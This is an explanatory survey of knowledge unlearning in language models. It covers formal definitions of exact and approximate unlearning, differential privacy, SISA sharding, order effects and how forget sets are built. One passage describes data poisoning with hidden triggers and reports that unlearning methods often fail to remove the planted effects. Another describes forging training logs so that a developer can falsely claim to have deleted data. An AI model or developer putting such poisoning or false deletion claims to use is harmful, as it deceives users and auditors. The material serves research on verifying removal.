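# Knowledge unlearning in language models: formal definitions, and how it differs from data deletion, model editing and safety fine-tuning

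## What it means to ask a language model to forget

Knowledge unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer holds some chosen information but keeps its other abilities. The information can range from one person's home address to a whole subject such as virology. Knowledge unlearning grew out of machine unlearning, an older task that aimed to remove the effects of particular training records, and researchers still use the two names loosely.

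Much of the difficulty of unlearning is in defining success. A model may still encode an answer it has stopped giving, and even if it never saw a particular document, it may have learned the same information from another.

### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The GPT-Neo models, used in the first experiments on knowledge unlearning, have between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

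Training needs a body of text and a measure of error. At each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next, and it adds up the errors into a quantity called the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability that the model gives to the true next token. Suppose the text says that a certain writer was born in Riga. If the model gives "Riga" a probability of 0.01 at that point, the word adds about 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. After each batch of text the program works out in which direction to move every parameter so that the loss falls, and moves each one slightly that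 way. This is gradient descent. After enough steps the model completes the sentence correctly, and in that sense it holds the fact.

Pretraining is the first and longest training run, over a very large and mixed collection of text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes it as the stage at which a model learns about language and the world by predicting tokens. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen collection. It updates the same parameters in the same way, and most unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

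### Why a fact is not a row in a database

A program can delete a row from a database by looking it up by its key and removing it, which leaves every other row unchanged. Similarly, the owner of a training set can search it for a name and remove the documents that match. A trained model is different because, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out, nobody can cleanly identify and delete a specific training example in its parameters.

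The way language models are trained makes it hard to remove the influence of a single document. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report written for an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, first notes that researchers do not know how a given item of data changes the parameters of a deep network, and that the best-known methods of estimating this take a lot of computation. Each update also starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so a document used early in training affects every later update, and subtracting that document's own update would not undo those later effects. The training program also draws batches in a random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models, and there is no single model that counts as the original minus one document.

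Facts are also hard to remove because they rarely appear in only one text. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of the statement that Biden is the US president, which at the time appeared in news articles, books and casual messages. Deleting any one of those texts would have changed almost nothing. Models can also produce things that were not in their training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image model's training data, the model might still produce something that looks like Spiderman.

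A developer who still has the training data can delete documents from it and train a new model from scratch. Shrishak finds that this works well for small models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call the cost prohibitive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. The developer also has to find the documents first, which is a large job when a fact is scattered over a trillion tokens.

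### From support vectors to knowledge

The idea of removing a training example from a model began outside privacy research. In 2000, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* presented an algorithm for training support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two groups of points. Each training point has a weight, and only the points with nonzero weights determine where the boundary runs. The algorithm adds points one at a time and adjusts the weights so that the solution stays exactly optimal for all the points seen so far. It can also run in reverse, reducing one point's weight to zero to reach the boundary that training without that point would have given. Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this decremental "unlearning" and wanted to use it to estimate how well a classifier will do on new data. One way to make that estimate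 is to leave out each point in turn and check whether a classifier trained on the others classifies it correctly, which normally takes a separate training run for every point.

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang used the term machine unlearning for reverting the effects of training data on a learned model. Privacy was only one of their motives. An attacker can slip false samples into the training data of a malware detector, and the operator must then remove them. Stray entries can also spoil recommendations. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

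Cao and Yang's method rewrites a learning algorithm so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, can work from counts of how often each feature appears in each class. To forget a sample, the program subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The neural networks behind language models have no such small set of sums, because their parameters result from a long series of updates, each of which depends on the one before.

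Over the following years, researchers saw unlearning mainly as a way to comply with the European Union's right to erasure. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought the problem to language models and coined the term knowledge unlearning. Earlier work on neural networks had mostly tried to make an image classifier forget a whole class, such as cats. Jang and colleagues were concerned about language models that reproduce private details from their training text. In 2021, the chatbot Iruda had drawn a lawsuit after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Their method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of training so that each step raises the loss given above on a chosen passage. It made GPT-Neo models stop reproducing the passages, with little or no damage to general ability in the larger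 models.

The "knowledge" in these experiments was still a string of text, 200 tokens long, taken from a collection of passages that are fairly easy to extract. A model that can no longer recite such a passage may well still answer a question about its content.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, defined unlearning as removing knowledge associated with certain concepts rather than particular strings, and they included copyrighted text and harmful or biased material as targets alongside private data. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe targets that were no longer tied to specific training records. One project in their survey tried to stop a model from producing Harry Potter content, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or the news. Other projects tried to remove dangerous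 abilities. The WMDP benchmark scores a method by how far it lowers the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and no list of documents defines what the model has to forget.

These purposes call for different evidence. Liu distinguishes revoking access to data, where an owner may want proof that the data has gone, from correcting a model, where a developer may accept one that seems safe enough. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the wider aim can become a well-defined task. They describe removal as acting on discrete items before training, and say it cannot reach a pattern that a model has drawn from many sources, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose keeping the term "machine unlearning" for the removal of specified records and using other terms for everything else. For now, this report uses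 "data unlearning" for changing a model so that it resembles one trained without certain records, and "knowledge unlearning" for changing it so that it no longer holds certain information, whichever records taught it.

### The case of Ilse Varn

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents, four of which mention an invented novelist, Ilse Varn. Documents 1 to 3 are her own posts, and each states that she was born in Riga. Document 4 reports that she won a prize open only to writers born in Riga, but never states her birthplace. Varn now asks the developer to remove her birthplace, and the developer could do any of the following.

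- Data deletion erases documents 1 to 3 from the stored training set and leaves the trained model exactly as it was.
- Data unlearning changes the model so that it resembles one trained on the other 997 documents, document 4 among them.
- Knowledge unlearning changes the model so that it no longer holds the fact that Varn was born in Riga, whether the fact came from her posts or from the report about the prize.
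- Model editing changes the model so that it gives a specified new answer, for instance that Varn was born in Tallinn.
- Refusal training, which is a part of safety fine-tuning, teaches the model to decline when someone asks where Varn was born.

Data unlearning and knowledge unlearning differ here because of document 4. A model trained on the remaining 997 documents could connect Varn with the rule of the prize and still give Riga as the most likely answer. Data unlearning would then have fully succeeded, but Varn would still have cause to complain. Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a simpler example, asking whether a model that must lose "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The answer matters in Varn's case because anyone who reads document 4 can name the city.

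Editing and refusal training raise a different doubt, about whether the old information has left the model. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) treat a replaced answer as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old one. They also note that blocking an output may leave the information recoverable. For example, a model that answers "Tallinn", or declines to answer, might still produce "Riga" when a user asks which city the winner of that prize comes from.

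### What a definition has to supply

Xu and colleagues observe that a fact may derive from records nobody can list, so a request to remove it needs an explicit target and a reference for evaluating the result. Any definition of unlearning must supply both, and must also specify what the model should preserve and how to test the result.

None of these choices is obvious, even for Varn. The target could be the one statement about Riga, or every statement from which a reader could work it out. The developer presumably wants to preserve the titles of her novels and the birthplaces of other writers. It is harder to decide whether to preserve the rule of the prize, which is true and public but is also half of the clue to her birthplace. The developer could compare the new model with one that never saw her posts, one that never saw her name, or the original, and could test it with only the direct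 question or also with questions about the prize.

Published definitions make these choices differently. Jang and colleagues want the model to forget a token sequence while maintaining its performance on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. They measure how much of the sequence the model generates from its opening words, and how often the model's most probable next token is the correct one. They count the sequence as forgotten once both figures are no higher than the average for text that was not in the model's training data.

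Si and colleagues want the new model's outputs to differ as much as possible from the original model's on the texts that represent the target, and as little as possible on all other training data. This is different from asking the model to behave as if it had never read the target texts. A model that had never read about Varn would still complete "Ilse Varn was born in" with the name of some city, and would give Riga a small probability, as it would many other cities. Jang and colleagues' rule lets the developer stop once the model predicts a passage no better than unseen text, although a model that predicted it much worse would also pass. Si and colleagues' objective has no stopping point, and a model that completed the sentence with gibberish could score better on it than one that merely had no information about Varn.

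## Data unlearning: matching a model that never saw the data

In data unlearning, the reference model is one that the original training procedure could have produced from everything except the forget set, which here means the exact records that somebody wants removed. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) formally defined this idea in *Making AI Forget You*. The UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, had emailed one of them to say that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the Biobank's data.

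### Why the definition compares distributions

Suppose the developer in the Varn example deletes her three posts and trains a new model on the other 997 documents. Because training is partly random, 100 such runs would give 100 different models. Perhaps 20 of them complete "Ilse Varn was born in" with Riga, and the other 80 complete it with other cities. An unlearned model that outputs Tallinn matches some of these models and not others, so comparing it with any single one makes little sense.

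Ginart and colleagues compare probabilities instead. Let $D$ be the training set, $F$ the forget set and $D \setminus F$ the records that remain. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, which receives the trained model, the data and the forget set. Exact unlearning means

$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F)$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. If retraining gives a model that names Riga with probability 0.20, then training on everything and unlearning afterwards must also give one with probability 0.20. The same has to hold for every other group of models that anyone could pick out. Ginart and colleagues state the condition for one record at a time, and require it for every training set and every record in it.

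A procedure that always returned a model naming Riga would fail, even though retraining could have produced each of those models. Xu and colleagues note that agreement on a finite list of prompts is also not enough, because the whole distribution of the parameters must match the distribution that retraining produces.

Retraining from scratch meets the definition trivially, so the challenge is to meet it with less computation. Ginart and colleagues did this for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups and describes each group by its centre, the average of its points. One of their algorithms rounds every centre to the nearest point of a grid during training and records each step. When someone asks for a deletion, the program checks whether any rounded centre would have come out differently without that point, and retrains if so. Usually none would, because one point among thousands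 barely moves an average, so the centres stay the same. This still counts as exact unlearning because the program has checked that retraining would produce the same centres. Across six datasets, their two algorithms handled deletions over 100 times more efficiently, on average, than the standard method.

### Almost the same distribution

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most formal work allows a small difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set a limit on the ratio of the two probabilities. For every set $T$ of possible models,

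$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(U(A(D), D, F) \in T)}{P(A(D \setminus F) \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a positive number chosen in advance. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 1.105. If retraining gives a model that names Riga with probability 0.20, unlearning must give one with a probability between about 0.181 and 0.221. At $\epsilon = 1$ the same limits are 0.074 and 0.544, which is not much of a promise.

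A looser version adds a second number, $\delta$ (delta):

$$P(U(A(D), D, F) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(A(D \setminus F) \in T) + \delta$$

The same inequality must hold with the two procedures swapped. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted range for the Riga models widens to between about 0.172 and 0.231. Delta matters most for rare outcomes. If retraining without Varn's posts never produces a model that recites one of them, then with $\delta = 0$ unlearning must never produce such a model either, but with $\delta = 0.01$ it may do so in up to one in a hundred runs.

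Ginart and colleagues had already sketched an approximate definition, but theirs limits the ratio in only one direction. Unlearning cannot make an outcome much more likely than retraining would, but it can reduce the outcome's probability to zero. They use delta for that limit, so the symbol means different things in the two papers.

Requiring the unlearned parameters to be close to the retrained ones is not enough, because they can still reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training record has its own weight, which is zero if the record was absent. An unlearning procedure might shrink that weight from 5 to 0.001. The parameters are then almost identical to the retrained ones, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight knows that the model was trained on the record. The weight is nonzero with probability 0 after retraining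 and probability 1 after unlearning, so no finite $\epsilon$ can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

Guo and colleagues therefore combine an approximate correction with noise. They work with linear classifiers whose loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single lowest point. To delete a record, they take one step from the old lowest point towards the new one. The step misses slightly, and the size and direction of the miss could reveal something about the deleted record, so when they first train the model, they add a random term to the loss that is large enough to hide the error. A language model's loss is not convex. The step also uses a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which would have $10^{18}$ entries for a language model with a billion parameters.

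A proof is needed because measurement is impractical. A developer would have to run each procedure about 3,000 times to tell a probability of 0.221 from one of 0.20 with reasonable confidence, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining even once.

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, changed the comparison by running the unlearning procedure on both sides, once with the real request and once on the retrained model with an empty request. Any noise that unlearning adds then appears on both sides, so the training procedure doesn't need to add any. On its own, this definition would accept a procedure that ignored its input and always returned the same useless model, since the two sides would be identical. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, rule this out by also requiring that an empty request leave the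 model nearly unchanged.

Matching a retrained model exactly does not guarantee a good model. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a program that stores the average of a set of numbers, which can remove any of them exactly by subtracting them and rescaling. Suppose 500 people report a 0 and 500 report a 1, and then 200 of those who reported a 1 withdraw. The exact average for the remaining 800 is 0.375, a worse estimate of the true rate in the population than the original 0.5. Sekhari and colleagues define the deletion capacity as the number of records a procedure can remove before its error on new data rises above a set limit. They prove that for some problems this capacity is always less than a fixed fraction of the training set, however much data the unlearning procedure can see.

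### What the definition owes to differential privacy

The two numbers come from differential privacy, a way of limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any single record changes the probability of every outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. This inequality has the same form as the one for unlearning, but it compares the outcomes of training on two datasets, and it must hold before anyone requests a deletion.

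A differentially private model therefore satisfies a deletion request without being changed. Guo and colleagues observe that training without the record would have given nearly the same distribution, so the unlearning procedure can return the model as it is. But private training makes most models much less accurate, even at large values of $\epsilon$.

The converse does not hold, because a model can support exact unlearning without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training points and gives each new point the label of the closest stored one. Deleting a stored point unlearns it exactly and takes almost no computation, but the classifier offers no privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an operation that published the entire dataset could support exact deletion, provided that it published the dataset without the deleted record afterwards.

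A differential privacy guarantee also has to cover every future deletion in advance. If the guarantee is $\epsilon = 0.1$ for one document, it weakens to 0.3 for Varn's three, and the permitted range around 0.20 widens to between 0.148 and 0.270. The developer must decide before training how many deletions to allow for, without knowing how many people will ask. An unlearning procedure runs after the requests arrive, so it can be tailored to the records being removed, and Sekhari and colleagues prove that this helps. For convex losses and a model with $d$ parameters, methods based on privacy can delete on the order of $n/\sqrt{d}$ of $n$ records before accuracy suffers, while their method can delete on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, a model with 10,000 parameters and 100,000 training records could delete about 1,000 records under privacy and about 10,000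 under their method. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later established tight limits on how many records the methods based on privacy can delete.

### SISA: planning for deletion before training

The best-known way to get exact unlearning for neural networks is to arrange training so that retraining takes little compute. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) calls its version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer splits the data into separate parts, or shards, and trains a model on each one independently. To answer a query, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by a vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data a slice at a time and saves the model's parameters before adding each new slice.

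Suppose the developer had split the 1,000 documents at random into ten shards, each with five slices. If Varn asks the developer to remove a post in the fourth slice of shard 7, the developer loads the parameters that the shard's model had after training on the first three slices and resumes training without the post. The other nine models stay the same because they were not trained on the post.

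The result matches what SISA training would have given without the post, but not what ordinary training of one large model would have given. The definition requires only the first, because $A$ stands for whichever training procedure the developer used. Even the match with SISA depends on how deletion requests arrive. Ginart and colleagues describe the problem for one of their clustering algorithms, which also divides up the data. If someone who knows the division always deletes from the same part, that part shrinks in a way that a fresh random division would not reproduce, and the distributions no longer match. Sekhari and colleagues say that sharding meets only a weaker standard, under which the output only has to be one that could have arisen without the data.

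SISA is impractical for a large language model at every stage. The developer has to choose it before training, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists. With ten shards, the developer must store ten models, plus the saved copies for each slice, and run all ten models for every token of output. Even a single request requires retraining on part of a shard, and the data to be deleted is rarely all in one shard. There is about a 72% chance that Varn's three posts would be in three different shards, and ten scattered requests would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average.

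The models would also be worse, since each learns from a tenth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA needs help on complex tasks, for instance from transfer learning, where every shard's model starts from a model already trained on other data. That would work for a developer who only needs to remove fine-tuning data. But a language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and the pretraining data would then be outside the shards.

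### The same parameters, with and without the data

SISA lets the developer make a claim about what the training program did. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can confirm a deletion by inspecting the finished model, because training can reach the same parameters with or without the data.

Their argument starts from a single step of gradient descent. The program computes a gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss) for each record in a batch, then uses the average of these gradients to update the parameters. Only the average affects the model, so two records with gradients of 2 and 4 produce the same step as two quite different records with gradients of 1 and 5. A real gradient has as many components as the model has parameters, so the match will be approximate.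 However, computations on different hardware also differ slightly, and anyone who checks a training run has to tolerate errors of that size.

Suppose a developer has kept a log of the training run and wants to avoid unlearning a record. For each batch that contained the record, the developer searches the remaining data for a substitute batch with nearly the same average gradient. Replacing the original batches with these substitutes produces a log of a run that never used the record but ends at the existing model's parameters. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and carried it out for standard models and datasets. The developer could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the record.

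This rules out any definition that counts a model as unlearned whenever training without the record could have produced its parameters. A model might recite Varn's post word for word and still pass, if someone could find enough substitute batches. The forged log is misleading because the developer picked the substitutes to imitate steps that the post had caused, so the post still indirectly determined the result. An ordinary training run on the remaining documents would have drawn its batches at random and would have been very unlikely to reach the same parameters.

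The argument weakens the definition by Ginart and colleagues less than the title of Thudi and colleagues' paper might suggest, because the definition describes a procedure rather than a single model. It covers the probability that the procedure gives each result, for every training set and request. But a user who receives one set of parameters still cannot tell which procedure produced it. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer can only claim to have run a particular algorithm, and should let an outside auditor check that claim.

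Because different data can produce the same model, there is a second problem, which affects honest developers. Many unlearning methods for language models use only the trained model and the forget set, since the rest of the training data is enormous or no longer available. Radić and colleagues show that these two inputs may not contain enough information. Their example is a simple learner that receives points on a line, some of them positive, and returns the position of the leftmost positive point. It returns 3 whether the positive points are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. If someone asks to delete the point at 3, the correct new answer is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the unlearning procedure receives the same model and the same request in both.

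Guessing at random does not help the procedure much, because in at least one of the two cases it will give the correct answer no more than half the time. Suppose the procedure returns a retrained model unchanged 99% of the time when it receives an empty request. In Sekhari and colleagues' comparison, the probability of a wrong answer is then at most 0.01 on the retrained side and at least 0.5 on the unlearned side. These probabilities differ by a factor of at least 50, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 3.9.

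A model can avoid this problem by storing more about its training data than its task requires. With a complete copy of the data, it could always compute the correct result. For learners like the one above, Radić and colleagues prove that the stored information must grow in proportion to the number of deletions the model must support. So a model that can unlearn when given only the forget set may first have to memorise more than an ordinary model, which is a drawback if the reason for unlearning is privacy.

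### Training in stages

Language models add a further complication because developers train them in stages. After pretraining, developers fine-tune them on instructions, specialised facts, reasoning and safe behaviour, and the order of the stages affects the final model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) conclude that what they call local methods, which update the model using only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot match retraining without information about the order. Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues used in the first experiments on knowledge unlearning, is a local method.

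The proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than data points. Take two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, and let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between their parameters. Both models then unlearn the same $k$ records by gradient ascent on the squared error. Let $X$ be the matrix of those records' inputs, $\eta$ the step size and $I$ the identity matrix. The correct outputs of the forgotten records enter both updates in the same way, so they cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. What remains after $t$ steps is

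$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0$$

Each step multiplies part of the difference between the two models by a number greater than 1. If that number is 1.1, this part grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The models' predictions on new data diverge at the same exponential rate. Eventually the predictions are too far apart for both models to be close to a single retrained model, so the method must have failed for at least one of the two.

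This argument is weak because it relies on a single retrained model. Under Ginart and colleagues' definition, the order of the stages is part of the training procedure, so two models trained in different orders might each need their own reference model. Yu and colleagues largely avoid this objection in their experiments on language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then made every model unlearn the refusals. Without the refusals, all four orders become the same three-stage training run, so the four versions of each model share one target.

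The four versions of each model responded differently to identical unlearning. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them in the first stage and by 2.9 when it had learned them in the last. In all but one combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had just learned the refusals. In one of the larger models, the effect on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between orderings. Two newer local methods with different loss functions showed the same dependence on order.

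In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one wording of a harmful answer also made another wording less likely. They taught a Llama model both wordings and then had it unlearn one. The targeted wording became less likely under all six training orders, but the other wording did so under only two.

This does not rule out data unlearning for language models in general. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use the retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods with greater access to the model or data. They also did not retrain a reference model to see which version came closest, since showing that the versions disagreed was enough for their purpose. But local methods are popular because they take little compute, and a developer who applies one to a downloaded model usually has no record of the order of its training stages.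 *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a wider range of methods for language models, including some that estimate the influence of individual records, and found none that produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

### Skills that came from the forget set

Matching a retrained model can also mean deliberately making the model worse. Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this definition, call a skill a derived capability if the model gained it from the forget set and can apply it to examples outside that set. They describe a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model and later has to unlearn them. Training on them improved the model's general reasoning, so it now solves problems that weren't in the forget set.

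Suppose, using invented figures, that the model solves 70% of new problems and that a model retrained without the solutions would solve 50%. An unlearned model that refuses every question from the forget set but still solves 70% of new problems has kept most of what the other company wanted removed. To comply, its score on new problems must fall to about 50%. A fall to 30% would also be a failure, because the developer was entitled to the skill that the remaining data would have taught. The 50% target comes from the retrained model, which serves as the reference. Without a reference model or a good substitute, nobody can say how much of the skill should go. Some benchmarks for language models do train such a reference on a small scale.

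Many developers would object to this result, since they usually hope to remove the data and keep the skill. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method which keeps the skill may be useful, but say it solves a different problem. That seems right as a reading of the definition. Whether the requester cares about the skill is a separate question. A company whose work was copied probably does, but Varn has no reason to mind if her posts slightly improved the model's grammar.

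Data poisoning offers a clean test of whether unlearning reaches such indirect effects. An attacker adds training examples designed to change how the model behaves elsewhere, for instance by making it misclassify any input that contains a certain trigger. The attack does not depend on the model reciting the examples, so a test for recitation would miss the damage. A model trained without the poisoned examples would not respond to the trigger, so the correct outcome is clear. Yoon and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) used poisoned samples as the whole of the forget set and tested whether unlearning removed their harmful effects. Across several types of attack and several model architectures, existing methods often failed to do so. Retraining without the samples would have removed these effects, so a method that left them in place had not matched retraining, even if it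 changed the model's outputs on the samples themselves.

### Varn after retraining

If the developer deletes Varn's three posts and retrains from scratch, the result is exact data unlearning, which no other method can improve on. Document 4 and its clue about the prize are still in the training set, so 20 of the 100 retrained models in the example name Riga.

Yoon and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour. They argue that if the remaining data contains the same information, both the retrained model and a properly unlearned one should be able to use it. They also accept that a retrained model may invent an answer when its training data no longer contains the evidence, so some of the other 80 models may confidently give Varn a false birthplace.

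The definition even rules out what Varn asked for. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the unlearned model must name Riga with a probability between 0.181 and 0.221. A procedure that made sure the model never named Riga would break that guarantee, as it would for any other value of $\epsilon$. The developer could add document 4 to the forget set, but its author is someone else, who has not asked for anything to be removed.

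## What the forget set and the retain set must contain

In data unlearning, the forget set is the list of records to remove and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Knowledge unlearning usually has no such list, so someone has to collect or write examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep. From here on, "forget set" and "retain set" mean these examples. The forget set is only a sample of the target.

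Benchmarks differ in how much of this work they leave to the developer, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, supplies the exact question-and-answer pairs used to train the model on them. WMDP supplies texts on hazardous subjects, which may or may not have been in the model's training data. RWKU names 200 famous people but supplies no training records, so the developer has to build the forget set from generated text.

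The experiments in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) deliberately separate the target from the forget set. The target is everything a model learned about one TOFU author from 20 question-and-answer pairs. The forget set is 20 new pairs about the same author, and the test includes the original 20.

*From Domains to Instances* (2026) describes the same gap as the difference between a "real" and an "ideal" forget set. The real set contains the training passages that state the target. The ideal set adds whatever carries the same information, including paraphrases and logical consequences that no training passage contained. For Ilse Varn, the real set is her three posts, and the ideal set also includes "Riga is Ilse Varn's birthplace" and "Varn was born in Latvia". A fact can be phrased in any number of ways, so nobody can write out the ideal set in full, and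 every forget set a developer uses is a selection from it.

### Covering every phrasing

A model that has unlearned one phrasing of a fact will often still produce the fact in response to another. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measured this with four topics, one of them the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They drew up 25 facts for each topic and asked for every fact in three ways:

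- A direct question names the topic and asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the answer, 73 seconds, and asks which shuttle it was.
- An indirect question leaves out the name and asks about the disaster of January 1986.

They counted a fact as forgotten only if none of these questions, in any of several paraphrases, brought it out.

In one test they unlearned the Challenger facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using only direct questions as the forget set. After unlearning with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on forget texts in a random direction, direct questions revealed 4% of the facts and reverse questions revealed all of them. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the target answers less likely than they were in the original model, direct questions revealed 16% and reverse questions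 92%. Both methods would have seemed successful if tested with direct questions alone.

Peleg and colleagues then added reverse questions to the forget set. The share of facts that at least one question could reveal fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and also fell for four other methods, but it stayed at 100% for RMU. They improved the retain set at the same time, so the reverse questions may not account for the whole drop. But most methods also leaked less on the indirect questions, which were never in the forget set.

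Coverage also means including everything the model has learned about the target. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* identifies the forget set's coverage and size as pivotal when the target is a whole person. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), lowering the required coverage from about 90% of what the model had learned about a person weakened unlearning but hardly changed performance on related people. So tests of the model's remaining abilities will not show that a narrow forget set has weakened unlearning.

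### The words that carry the fact

Most words in a forget set have nothing to do with the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", where only "Carrie" needs to be removed. Gradient ascent on the whole sentence raises the loss on every word, so it also makes the model worse at ordinary phrases like "first published novel is".

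They propose narrowing the target to the model's next-token probabilities at the point where the title begins, given the question and the words before it. For Varn, these would be the probabilities that follow "Ilse Varn was born in". When they compared models before and after unlearning, the largest changes were at such positions.

Without this precision, unlearning can act mainly on the wrong words. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) distinguishes an answer's template, which many answers share, from its keywords, such as an author's name. Unlearning suppressed the template words more than the keywords. The paper proposes rewriting the forget questions in varied forms so that they don't all share one template. Varied phrasing therefore improves precision as well as coverage.

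Marking the informative words by hand takes too long for a large forget set. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, found that these words tend to have higher entropy (the model spreads its probability over more alternatives). They use entropy to set each token's weight. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, also report that unlearning only selected tokens works on the target and does much less damage elsewhere.

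However, which word is informative depends on the direction of the question. It is "Riga" after "Ilse Varn was born in", but Varn's name after "A prize-winning novelist born in Riga is". A developer who suppresses her name too broadly will also damage the model's answers about her novels.

### Where the knowledge came from

When the target is a person or a subject, the developer rarely knows which records the model learned about it from. *Opt-Out* (2024) explains that companies often keep their pretraining data secret, and that even with access, isolating all the data about one person would be extremely hard.

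The developer may then overestimate or underestimate what the model knows. Suppose Varn sends the developer a list of facts to remove. She includes an old address that none of the 1,000 documents mentions, and she leaves out the prize because she has never seen document 4. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls this forget-set misalignment. Omitting the prize leaves that information in the model. Including the address is also harmful, because training the model to forget something it never learned changes its parameters for no benefit and can substantially reduce its general ability.

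*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) notes that models have often learned a fact only partly, especially if it concerns someone obscure, and that ignoring this can inflate estimates of how well unlearning worked. If the original model gave Riga a probability of 0.05, a low probability after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning worked. Researchers therefore often check first that the model can answer the questions in the forget set. *Opt-Out* uses people with popular Wikipedia pages for the same reason, which makes the results easier to interpret but the unlearning requests less typical.

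A developer who cannot access the training data can have a language model write the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) generates textbook-style text on whole subjects and describes the result as an approximation of the domain to be removed. *From Domains to Instances* also generates variants of a single statement. The method in *Confess What You Know* questions the model itself to find out what it has memorised, and comes close to a gold standard on several measures without access to the training data.

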